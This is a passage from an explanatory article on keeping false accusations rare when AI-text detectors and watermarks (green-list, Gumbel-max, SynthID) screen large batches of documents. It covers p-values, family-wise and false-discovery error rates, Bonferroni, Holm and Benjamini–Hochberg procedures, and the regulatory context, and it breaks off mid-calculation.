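# Controlling false accusations when screening large volumes of text for AI authorship

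## How a small error rate becomes a large number of accused authors

AI-text detection means judging from a document's wording whether a language model wrote it. Editors run detectors on submissions, teachers run them on coursework, and AI developers have reason to run them on web pages to keep machine-written text out of their next models' training data. A detector only flags text, and the flag becomes a false accusation when someone acts on it against a person who wrote the text unaided. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reported on writers who say that editors wrongly accused them of using AI, and who were left guessing what in their prose had triggered the flag.

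Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-written, and people usually state the rate of this error per document. At a rate of one in a hundred, which sounds tolerable for a single essay, a detector would wrongly flag 100,000 of ten million human-written documents. Long before language models existed, statisticians faced the same problem in medical trials and in screening chemicals for new drugs, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

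### Two kinds of detector

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer puts into text while a model generates it. A detector with the right secret number, called the key, can later test for the signal. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID as a family of such systems for images, video, audio and text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) cites SynthID's use in Google's Gemini models as an example of text watermarking at scale.

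*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the scheme that is easiest to follow. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pick each one from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. Before each pick, the watermarking program uses a hash function to turn the preceding token and the key into a number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. In the simplest version, the model can use only green tokens, which damages the text wherever only one word makes sense. For example, "Obama" should follow "Barack" even if it is on the red list. A softer version therefore adds a constant to the scores of the green tokens just before the model converts its scores into probabilities. This makes the model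 favor green tokens when many words would fit, but changes almost nothing when only one would.

Anyone with the key can detect the watermark without the language model, by rebuilding the green list at each position and counting how many of the document's tokens are on it. A person who has never seen the lists will choose green tokens at a rate of about γ by chance. In one example from the paper, γ is a quarter and the passage is 36 tokens long, so a human author would use about 9 green tokens on average. The watermarked passage has 28, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

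Some trained detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to separate human from machine prose by its style; others measure how probable each word is according to a language model. Neither kind needs a hidden signal such as a watermark, so both can score text from any source, and an editor with a submission of unknown origin will usually use one. However, a detector's design doesn't determine how human documents will score. The operator has to measure this on a calibration set, a collection of documents that people are known to have written, and then set the threshold so that only the tolerable share of those documents scores above it. With 10,000 documents, a 1% threshold is based on the hundred highest scores, but the set is far too small to establish a threshold for an error rate of one in a million.

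### From a score to a flag

Both kinds of detector reduce a document to a single score and flag the document if the score passes a threshold. To calculate how often a detector wrongly flags documents, statisticians start with a null hypothesis, the assumption under test. Here, the null hypothesis is that the document was produced without the AI system or watermark that the detector looks for. For the green-list scheme, Kirchenbauer and colleagues state it as the text having been produced with no knowledge of the red list rule. An essay written by another company's model also satisfies the null hypothesis of a SynthID test, so a low score on a watermark test does not rule out AI use.

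For the green list, the natural score is the count of green tokens, rescaled so that texts of different lengths are comparable. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical variation due to chance. In watermarked text, the surplus grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so long watermarked texts are easy to detect and short ones are hard.

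The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a text with 65 green tokens out of 100 when half the vocabulary is green. Its p-value is the probability of getting 65 or more heads in 100 fair coin tosses, which is on the order of one in a thousand. A detector that flags p-values below 1% would flag this text, but one that flags only p-values below one in a million would not.

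The cut-off on the p-value is also the error rate that the operator has agreed to in advance. The false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that a detector flags, and the symbol α stands for its target value. If the p-values are right, flagging everything below α flags at most a share α of human documents. With a watermark there is some ground for expecting them to be right, because the behaviour of the score under the null hypothesis follows from how the key builds the lists and requires no sample of human prose. Such a test has a known null. (Repeated phrases and unlucky keys can upset it.)

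A detector's power is the share of machine-written documents that it flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured it on roughly 500 texts of 200 tokens each, generated by a small open model with half the vocabulary green. They flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which requires about 128 green tokens out of 200 and corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. With ordinary random sampling, 98.4% of the watermarked texts passed the threshold. Most of the missed texts had little freedom in word choice, typically where the model was reproducing memorised text. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the power.

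### The most powerful test

A better score can improve the trade-off between false accusations and missed AI text, but only up to a limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933) worked out that limit in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They compared the two kinds of error to those of a court, which may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the punishment and on the danger to the community, and they left that judgement to whoever uses the test, who must fix the rate of wrongful convictions before the mathematics can be applied.

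A document x has probability p₀(x) if the null hypothesis is true and p₁(x) if the machine wrote it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood-ratio test has the most power among all tests with a false positive rate of at most α. This test flags x whenever p₁(x)/p₀(x) is greater than a constant chosen to make the false positive rate equal α.

The proof compares the documents that the likelihood-ratio test flags with those that any rival test flags at the same false positive rate. Once the documents common to both sets are removed, the remaining sets have the same total probability under the null hypothesis, so they contribute equally to false positives. Every document flagged only by the likelihood-ratio test has a ratio above the constant, while every document flagged only by the rival has a ratio no higher than it. The likelihood-ratio test therefore catches at least as much machine-written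 text as the rival at the same false positive rate.

Choosing a worse score means missing more true cases at the same false positive rate. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a statistician has five measurements from a population whose mean is known and wants to find out whether the population's standard deviation is larger than assumed. They compared two tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%. When the standard deviation was twice the assumed value, the test from their lemma failed to detect the difference 42% of the time, while a test based on the ordinary sample variance, which doesn't use the known mean, failed 49% of the time.

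Computing the lemma's ratio requires knowing both distributions. A watermark's designer knows p₀, but p₁ depends on what the language model was likely to write. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal score for a scheme by Aaronson and Kirchner, which gives each candidate token a secret random number r between 0 and 1 and favours tokens with high values. The optimal score adds up (1/p − 1) ln r over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. Whoever runs the test therefore needs the model, and there is no exact formula for the p-value. In the paper's experiments, the score produced extremely low p-values on untouched watermarked text, but any attack on the text raised them to at least the level of the simpler score. A plain sum or count that needs only the key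 has somewhat less power but is much easier to use.

Trained detectors are in a worse position because neither distribution is available. Nobody can write down the probability of every document a human might produce. A classifier can learn to approximate the likelihood ratio from samples, but how close it comes to the best possible test depends on those samples.

### Ten million documents

If an operator runs a detector over m human-written documents, each with the same chance α of a false flag, the expected number of false flags is mα. This is the average over many repetitions of the screening. It holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the expected total is always the sum of each document's chance of a false flag. For example, suppose a detector has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it flag every document, and otherwise flags none. Over ten million documents, the expected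 number of false flags is still 100,000.

The probability of at least one false flag, however, depends on whether the errors are independent. A single human document is not flagged with probability 1 − α. If the errors are independent, none of the m documents is flagged with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − α)^m. This chance rises quickly even for small batches. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), a paper on automated research, gives the textbook cases for α = 5%, where the chance exceeds 64% with twenty tests and 99% with a hundred. But in the extreme case of the faulty detector, the chance would stay at 1% regardless of batch size.

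The table below shows how many of ten million human-written documents would be falsely flagged at each error rate. The second column gives the corresponding threshold for the green-token test, for texts of 100 tokens with half the vocabulary green.

| Target false positive rate α | Green tokens needed out of 100 | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
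| 1% | 63 | 100,000 | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 66 | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 74 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 5 in a billion | 79 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Token counts are whole numbers, so the real error rate at each cut-off is somewhat lower than the target. The last two columns use the target rate.

An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false flag in a batch of ten million documents has to set α at about five in a billion, which is two million times stricter than the 1% that seemed reasonable for one essay. Even the watermarking experiment's cut-off of z > 4, which has a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, would flag about 300 out of ten million human documents.

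The green-token column also shows why people who work on watermarks find such rates less alarming than they sound. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to five in a billion raises the threshold from 63 green tokens to 79, which a strongly watermarked text may well reach, particularly if it is long. The operator of a trained detector has no such column to consult, and would need hundreds of millions of human documents just to see one error at that lower rate.

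### Two ways to count errors in a batch

The last column of the table is the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of flagging at least one human-written document in the batch. With ten million human documents and α at one in a million, the FWER is 99.995%, although only about ten documents are falsely flagged. The FWER does not distinguish between ten false flags and 100,000.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the false discovery rate (FDR). Let R be the number of documents the detector flags and V the number of those that humans wrote. The FDR is the expected value of V/R, the share of flagged documents that are human-written. This share counts as zero when the detector flags nothing. The family-wise error rate (FWER), by contrast, is the probability that V is at least 1.

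Benjamini and Hochberg showed that the false discovery rate (FDR) is never larger than the family-wise error rate (FWER). If every document in the batch is human-written, every flag is false, so both rates equal the probability of flagging anything. If some of the documents are machine-written, the FDR is often far smaller than the FWER. A method that limits the FWER therefore also limits the FDR, while a method that limits only the FDR can flag more documents.

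They preferred the FDR because an error does less harm among many correct findings. One of their examples was a laboratory that screens chemicals for possible drugs, where too large a share of false leads would burden the next phase of work. This reasoning applies only partly to authors. Unlike a chemical, an innocent author is harmed by being flagged, and that harm is no smaller when many of the others flagged did use AI.

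### How many of the accused are innocent

The FDR depends on the base rate, which is the share of documents in the batch that machines wrote. Suppose machines wrote 2% of the ten million documents, the detector has 80% power, and α is 1%.

If 200,000 of 10 million documents are machine-written, and the detector flags 160,000 of them along with 1% of the 9.8 million human-written ones, it flags 258,000 documents in total. Humans wrote 98,000 of these, so if somebody acts on every flag, 38% of the accusations are false even though the detector is working exactly as specified.

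A false positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of human-written documents. The result surprises people who read that rate as the chance that a flagged author is innocent, which also depends on the share of documents written by machines. If machines wrote 20% of the batch, the detector would produce 80,000 false flags and 1.6 million true ones, so under 5% of the flagged documents would be human-written. If machines wrote 0.2%, it would produce 99,800 false flags and 16,000 true ones, and 86% of the flagged documents would be human-written. A detector that works well on a website full of generated spam can therefore work poorly for a journal whose contributors nearly all write their own work.

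If the power stayed at 80%, lowering α to 0.1% would reduce the false flags in the original batch to 9,800 and the FDR to just under 6%. Lowering α to one in a million would reduce the false flags to about ten and the FDR to 0.006%. The FWER would still be above 99.9%, so the screening would almost certainly accuse at least one person falsely. Whether that result is acceptable depends on which of the two rates the operator has promised to control. In practice, raising the threshold to lower α would also reduce the power, by an amount that depends on the detector and the length of the texts.

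Neyman and Pearson described a test as a rule of behaviour. Whoever follows it will not be wrong too often in the long run, but cannot learn from it whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. This matters less when the p-value is very small. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ leaves them extremely certain that a machine wrote the passage, and if the p-value is right, no plausible base rate would overturn that conclusion. A plausible base rate could overturn it for a document that has just cleared a 1% threshold, and a large batch with few machine-written texts will contain many such documents.

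### The view from one author

The same arithmetic applies to a person who writes a lot. A weekly columnist produces 200 texts in under four years. At α = 1%, the columnist should expect two false flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, and it passes 50% at the 69th text. Over the same 200 texts, the chance would be 18% at α = 0.1% and about 0.02% at one in a million.

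Errors on a single author's texts may well not be independent, since an author's habits of style carry over from one text to the next. A trained detector might repeatedly flag a writer whose natural prose resembles machine output, and never flag another writer. The average would still be two flags for every 200 texts, but the flags would be spread very unevenly among authors.

An editor who runs a detector on one submission and gets a positive result sees only that result and the 1% error rate, not the columnist's other 199 texts, which other editors checked and passed without comment. The flag therefore looks like a one-in-a-hundred event to the editor, even though the columnist was almost certain to be flagged sooner or later. According to Johnston, some writers fear that they could lose their reputation or a job over a false flag before they have had any chance to prove the detector wrong.

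There are four main positions on how to keep false accusations rare. Some researchers would apply one very strict threshold to every document. *TextSeal* (2026), a watermarking paper, presents a detector that limits the chance of accusing a wholly human text to a level fixed in advance, whatever the text's length. Others would control errors over the whole batch. An experiment in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) took this approach with pools of 1,000 texts, 200 of them watermarked. Its target false discovery rate was 10%, meaning that on average no more than 10% of the flagged texts should be flagged wrongly. Defenders of trained detectors argue that no watermark is necessary if the operator calibrates the threshold on enough human writing of the right kind. Some critics hold that nobody should accuse an author based on a score alone, however low its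 stated error rate.

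## The case for one strict threshold applied to every document

Watermark designers deal with scale simply by making α so small that the size of the batch hardly matters. With α at one in a billion, an operator who screens ten million human-written documents a day should expect about one false flag every hundred days. Designers can set such a rate without measuring it on human text because they know how the watermark's detection score is distributed when no watermark is present.

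Human authors who have never seen the key cannot know which words it favours. Averaged over all the keys the designer might have drawn, their chance of a false flag is therefore the same whatever their style, subject or first language. (The average need not hold for the one key in use.)

A fixed threshold also makes each result depend only on the author's own text. Some methods for controlling the false discovery rate calculate their cut-off from all the p-values in the batch, so the same essay might be flagged in one batch and not in another. With a fixed threshold, the operator can publish the rule in advance, and anyone with the key can repeat the calculation.

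### Exact p-values for two watermarks

The argument depends on p-values that are right even when they are tiny. For the green-list scheme, suppose that a human wrote a text of T tokens. Each token is green with probability γ, and the lists at different positions are independent. Any particular pattern with k green tokens has probability γᵏ(1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(T, k) such patterns, where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of T. The p-value of a text with s green tokens is the total probability of all counts from s upwards:

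p-value = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ(1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = s to T.

This is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. In their 2023 paper, Fernandez and colleagues proposed using it instead of the z-score, along with a similar formula for Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme, which researchers call Gumbel-max. That scheme picks the candidate token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where r is the token's secret random number and p is the probability the model gave it. Averaged over the random numbers, the scheme still picks each token with probability p, so researchers call the watermark distortion-free.

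To test a text, the detector recomputes r for each token that appears and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). If a human wrote the text, each r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that −ln(1 − r) exceeds some value x is then the chance that r exceeds 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is e⁻ˣ. Each token thus contributes an exponential random variable with mean 1, and the sum of T independent ones has a gamma distribution. The p-value of a total score s is

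p-value = e⁻ˢ (1 + s + s²/2! + … + sᵀ⁻¹/(T − 1)!).

Neither formula has a term for the author, language or topic, and standard software can evaluate both instantly. Both assume that the tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

### Why the z-score is unsafe for very small error rates

The z-score from the green-list scheme can be converted to a p-value only if the score follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, it nearly does when the text is long, but the theorem limits only the absolute error of the approximation. An error of a tenth of a percentage point matters little at a 5% threshold, but it is a thousand times larger than a threshold of one in a million.

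The table compares the two calculations for three texts of 100 tokens, each with a z-score of about 5.

| Scheme and score | Normal approximation | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Half the vocabulary green, 75 green tokens | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A quarter of the vocabulary green, 47 green tokens | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gumbel-max, score of 150 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

With half the vocabulary green, the binomial distribution is symmetric and the normal curve fits well. The other two distributions have a longer tail on the side that leads to accusations. An operator who ran the Gumbel-max test on ten million human texts of this length, with the cut-off at z = 5, would expect about three false flags under the normal curve but get about 59.

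Short texts make the error worse. For Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 36-token passage, the binomial formula gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, more than 700 times the 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ they reported. The passage is still almost certainly watermarked, but an operator who compared the reported figure with a threshold of one in a trillion would flag it even though its binomial p-value is above that threshold.

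### The price in text length

A lower α requires a higher score, and an operator who wants to keep the same power needs longer texts. For the green list, let g be the share of green tokens in watermarked text. The threshold is z_α standard deviations above the γT green tokens expected by chance, where z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For the detector to catch 95% of watermarked texts, their average count gT has to be another 1.645 of its own standard deviations above that threshold. Solving for T gives

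T = [(z_α √(γ(1 − γ)) + 1.645 √(g(1 − g))) / (g − γ)]².

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 65% of the tokens in watermarked text are green. At α = 1 in 100,000, z_α is 4.265. The numerator is then 2.13 + 0.78, and dividing it by 0.15 and squaring gives a required length of about 380 tokens. At α = 1 in ten billion, z_α is 6.361 and the required length is about 700 tokens, or roughly 500 English words. The table gives the lengths for other watermark strengths. It uses the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning when half the vocabulary is green.

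| Green share in watermarked text | α = 1% | α = 1 in 100,000 | α = 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56 | 130 | 240 |
| 65% | 170 | 380 | 700 |
| 60% | 390 | 860 | 1,590 |
| 55% | 1,570 | 3,480 | 6,400 |

Designers find this position attractive because, across a row of the table, making false flags 100,000 times rarer less than doubles the length required. The probability of a high green share by chance falls exponentially as a text gets longer, so each further tenfold cut in α requires a roughly constant number of extra tokens, about 64 in the 65% row.

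Within each column, the required length is inversely proportional to the square of the surplus of green tokens, so a watermark with a third of the surplus needs about nine times as much text. For most real documents, the strength of the watermark matters far more than the choice of α.

### Short posts, code and edited text

Consider a 50-token social media post from a model whose output is 65% green. At α = 1 in 100,000, the exact test requires at least 41 green tokens, but posts like this one have 32.5 on average. The test would catch fewer than one in a hundred of them.

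At 200 tokens, the length of a long paragraph, the share of watermarked texts the test catches depends heavily on the false positive rate, α. When α is 1%, the test requires 117 green tokens and catches about 98% of watermarked texts. At one in 100,000 it requires 131 and catches 47%, and at one in ten billion it requires 145 and catches under 2%.

A watermark needs freedom in word choice as well as enough text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes proofread text as a hard case, because nearly all the words are the author's own, and says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite existing documents with a watermark. The method worked well on books and encyclopedia articles but much less well on Python functions, which had to keep working after the rewrite. Scoring only the positions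 where the model had a real choice brought modest gains.

Editing a text weakens its watermark by more than the share of tokens changed. If the random numbers at each position depend on the preceding token, changing one token also disturbs the evidence from the next. When someone replaces 30% of tokens at random, only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of neighbouring pairs survive. The surplus of green tokens falls by about half, so the text must be about four times as long to give the same power. If the numbers depend on the four preceding tokens, only 17% of five-token groups survive.

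In their 2023 paper, Fernandez and colleagues measured detection rates on 10,000 replies from a small chatbot at α = 1 in 100,000, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and random numbers that depended on one preceding token. With a moderate watermark, which added 2.0 to the scores of green tokens, the exact test caught 41% of unedited replies and 5% after 30% of the tokens were replaced. Adding 4.0 instead raised these rates to 88% and 58%. For Gumbel-max at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how varied the model's word choice is), the same edits lowered the detection rate from 66% to 20%.

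### Scoring without the model's probabilities

Some of this lost power could in principle come back through the likelihood-ratio score, if the detector had the model's probabilities. In the green-list scheme, let δ be the constant that the program adds to the scores of green tokens, and let G be the total probability that the model gave to green tokens at some position before the watermark. If the alternative is unmarked text from the same model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one token is

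δ − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)G) if the token is green, and −ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)G) if it is red.

Summed over the text, this is δ times the number of green tokens, minus a correction for each position. The correction matters most where only one word is likely. If "Obama" is the only word that fits after "Barack" and happens to be green, G is close to 1 and the two terms cancel, so the token adds no evidence, whereas a plain count would include it as one more green token.

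Gumbel-max behaves similarly. When the watermarking program picks a token to which the model gave probability p, the token's secret number r averages 1/(1 + p). The average is 0.5 for a token that was certain to appear, the same as in human text, and 0.91 for a token with a one-in-ten chance. Unlikely tokens therefore provide most of the evidence, but a detector without the model cannot identify them. Even an operator who has the model usually lacks the prompt. Fernandez and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty computed from watermarked text alone differed from its uncertainty during writing, when it also had the original document.

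To find optimal scores, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) first choose a pivotal statistic, a quantity computed from the text and the key whose distribution in human-written text does not depend on what the human wrote. The number r in Gumbel-max is one example. Any score built from such numbers has a known null distribution, so a designer can fix the false positive rate and then look for the score with the most power. Since the model's probabilities are unknown, a natural standard is to choose the score that does best against the least favourable probabilities the designer thinks plausible. This score misses some texts that the full likelihood ratio would have caught, but it keeps the false positive rate for human authors at the chosen level.

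### Who runs text watermarks, and at what error rates

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all deployed text watermarks. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Google puts its SynthID watermark into most of its AI-generated text. Google DeepMind published the text version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users before releasing SynthID-Text widely, and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings.

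SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament among candidates. In every round, or layer, the key assigns each candidate a value, g, and candidates with higher values tend to win. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, explains the test. In human text, each g is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average over m layers and n tokens is close to one half, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4mn)). With 30 layers and 200 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.0065, and a text would need an average of about 0.528 to pass a threshold of one in 100,000. The sum of the g values is binomial, so this test has an exact p-value too.

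That guarantee applies only if the operator uses this test. Google's open SynthID Text tools also include a trained detector that returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", according to Vappingo, an editing service. A threshold learned from examples does not come from an exact formula. Vappingo also reports that Google's public verification service checks images, video and audio, but not pasted text.

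In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists nineteen models that now support the watermark, though six may not carry it reliably at non-default sampling settings. Anthropic limits detector access to selected companies and eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and universities. Neither the help page nor the announcement gives a false positive rate. The help page describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", partly because people use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing. A translation carries the watermark in full because Claude chose every word. The null hypothesis is therefore false, and no choice of α protects the person who wrote the original.

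OpenAI took longer to release a text watermark. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company believed its method had a low false positive rate for individual texts but would still produce many false positives across large volumes. In October 2026, OpenAI began adding a watermark called textGrain to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union. Customers who build on its models can opt in worldwide, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that textGrain "matched or exceeded" SynthID for text. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported that the company's own tests show editing can weaken the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes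 watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and the company is opening access to researchers first.

The timing of the recent launches comes from European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Timewell (2026), a company blog, says the grace period for systems already on the market ends on 2 December. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but the law sets no numerical error rate.

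The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, requires companies that sign it to demonstrate "low error rates" on texts of varied length and content, but it doesn't give a number either. It exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens. At about that length, a test with a one-in-100,000 false-positive rate has less than even odds of detecting a watermark with 65% green tokens. The Code acknowledges that detectors for plain text may give misleading results, and lets companies restrict access to them to verified experts for now. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission counted 103 signatories to the section for providers by 18 November, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

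By February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One option is a shared service that tests each document for every company's watermark. Each test would be another chance to falsely match a human text, so the service would need stricter thresholds to keep false accusations from increasing. Puccetti (2026) describes such a service in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission. Puccetti also warns that watermarks that survive heavy editing can be forged, because someone can change what a watermarked text says without removing the mark.

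The legal and commercial record thus shows that watermarking at scale is practical, but not that anyone operates at a false positive rate of one in a billion. Academic tests do not provide that evidence either. In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had AI agents invent more than fifty new watermarks, some of which beat earlier schemes on detectability, text quality and resistance to editing. They measured detection on replies of 200 to 300 tokens at a false positive rate of 1%. A scheme that performs best at 1% may still need far longer texts at the rates a platform would want.

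### The watermarked text that a strict test misses

Critics object that very strict thresholds miss most lightly watermarked text, and the evidence supports them. In the chatbot experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, a threshold with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 detected the weakest green-list watermark, with a constant of 1.0, in only 2% of unedited replies.

Loosening the threshold would catch some of these texts but wrongly flag many more human ones. Suppose a batch contains ten million documents, each 200 tokens long, and 2% of them come from a watermarked model with 65% green tokens. A test with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 catches about 94,000 of the machine-written texts and wrongly flags about 98 human ones. A test with a 1% rate catches about 195,000 and wrongly flags up to 98,000. The looser test therefore wrongly flags nearly one more human text for each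 additional machine-written text it catches. Anyone who would act against the author should reject that trade-off, but an AI developer who only wants to filter training data could reasonably accept it, because filtering accuses nobody.

Another response is to make the watermark stronger. In the same chatbot experiment, raising the constant from 1.0 to 4.0 increased detection from 2% to 88%, but an automatic score for how similar the replies were in meaning to the unwatermarked ones fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Distortion-free schemes avoid this loss of similarity, but *WaterMax* (2024) argues that they are inherently limited in how detectable they can be. Its method has the model write several versions of each passage and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. This strengthens the signal without altering the model's probabilities, but the extra computing makes it too expensive for most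 commercial services.

An operator can also pool texts from the same source. Twenty posts of 50 tokens from one account make 1,000 tokens, and if all of them are watermarked at 65% green, a single test at a threshold of one in ten billion would flag the account more than 99% of the time. If a human wrote half of the posts, that chance falls to about 5%. The result applies to the account as a whole, so it cannot show which posts a machine wrote.

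## The case for controlling errors over the whole batch

When an operator screens a million documents, whoever acts on the resulting list of suspected texts needs to know how many of the accused writers are innocent. A fixed threshold limits how often human-written documents are flagged, but those documents can still make up 1% of the list or 90% of it, depending on how much machine-written text the batch contains. Supporters of batch control want a guarantee that limits the errors in the list.

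Liu (2026) argues in *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* that when people run AI-text detectors over whole collections of reviews, assignments or web pages, the choice of threshold matters as much as the quality of the score.

Statisticians had worked out the main procedures by 2001. Each takes a p-value for every document in the batch and returns the set of documents to flag.

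### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni procedure controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of flagging at least one human-written document. With m documents and a target of α, it flags every document whose p-value is at most α/m. Boole's inequality states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Each human-written document has at most an α/m chance of being flagged, and there are at most m of them, so the chance of flagging any of them is at most α. This holds no matter how the documents' scores depend on one another.

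The same correction can limit false matches within a single document. *TextSeal* searches a text for watermarked passages by testing many windows within it, and each window is another chance of a false match. If the search can return up to three passages, it multiplies the p-value for a match on two of 100 windows by 4,950, the number of possible pairs, and then by three. An operator who screens a batch this way must still correct for the number of documents.

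*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) presents a way to flag more documents with the same guarantee. The procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags all the documents before it.

Suppose the batch contains m₀ human documents. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of them has a p-value of α/m₀ or less is at most α. If none does, Holm's procedure cannot flag a human document, because at most m − m₀ machine-written documents can come before the first human one in the sorted list. The limit at that point is therefore at most α/m₀, which is below that document's p-value, so the procedure stops. So the chance of flagging any human document is at most α.

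Holm recommended replacing Bonferroni with this procedure everywhere, since it never flags fewer documents and requires no extra assumption. In one of his examples, four of ten tests had true null hypotheses, four had very strong effects, and two had moderate effects. His procedure raised the chance of detecting both moderate effects from 44% to 57%. The gain is small when nearly all null hypotheses are true, as they usually are in screening for AI text. After 16,000 flags in a batch of a million, Holm's limit is only 1.6% higher than Bonferroni's.

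### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg wanted a procedure that controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of human documents among those flagged. For a target of q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call them p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎, …, p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m.
3. Flag the k documents with the smallest p-values, or none if no such k exists.

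One of their examples was a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Bonferroni at 5% sets the limit for every p-value at 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and accepts three differences as real. The new procedure sets the limit for the fourth p-value at 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so it also accepts the fourth difference, which was the reduction in deaths. No later p-value meets its own limit.

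The procedure can also be read as a search for the loosest acceptable threshold. If an operator flags every document with a p-value up to t, the expected number of false flags is at most mt. Dividing mt by the number of documents flagged gives a cautious estimate of the share of flags that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure picks the threshold that flags the most documents while keeping this estimate at or below q.

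If the documents' scores are independent, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of human documents. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) gave a simple proof in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*. A human document on a list of k flagged documents contributes 1/k to the false share. It can be on such a list only if its p-value is at most kq/m, which has a probability of at most kq/m. Multiplying that probability by 1/k gives at most q/m. This is then multiplied by the probability that the other documents' p-values would produce a list of length k, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all lengths. Each human document therefore adds at most q/m to the FDR, and all m₀ of them add at most q × m₀/m.

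The proof makes no assumption about how machine-written documents score, so the operator does not need to know the watermark's strength. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the proof also covers whole-number scores, such as counts of green tokens.

### One batch under each procedure

Suppose a batch has a million documents, 20,000 of them watermarked. The detector catches 80% of the watermarked ones. Bonferroni at 5% sets the threshold at 5 in 100 million, and the expected number of falsely flagged human-written documents is 0.05.

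Under Benjamini–Hochberg at 1%, the threshold depends on the number of flags, which in turn depends on the threshold. At a threshold of t, the detector flags 16,000 watermarked documents and about 980,000t human ones. The procedure needs t to be no more than 1% of the share of the batch that it flags:

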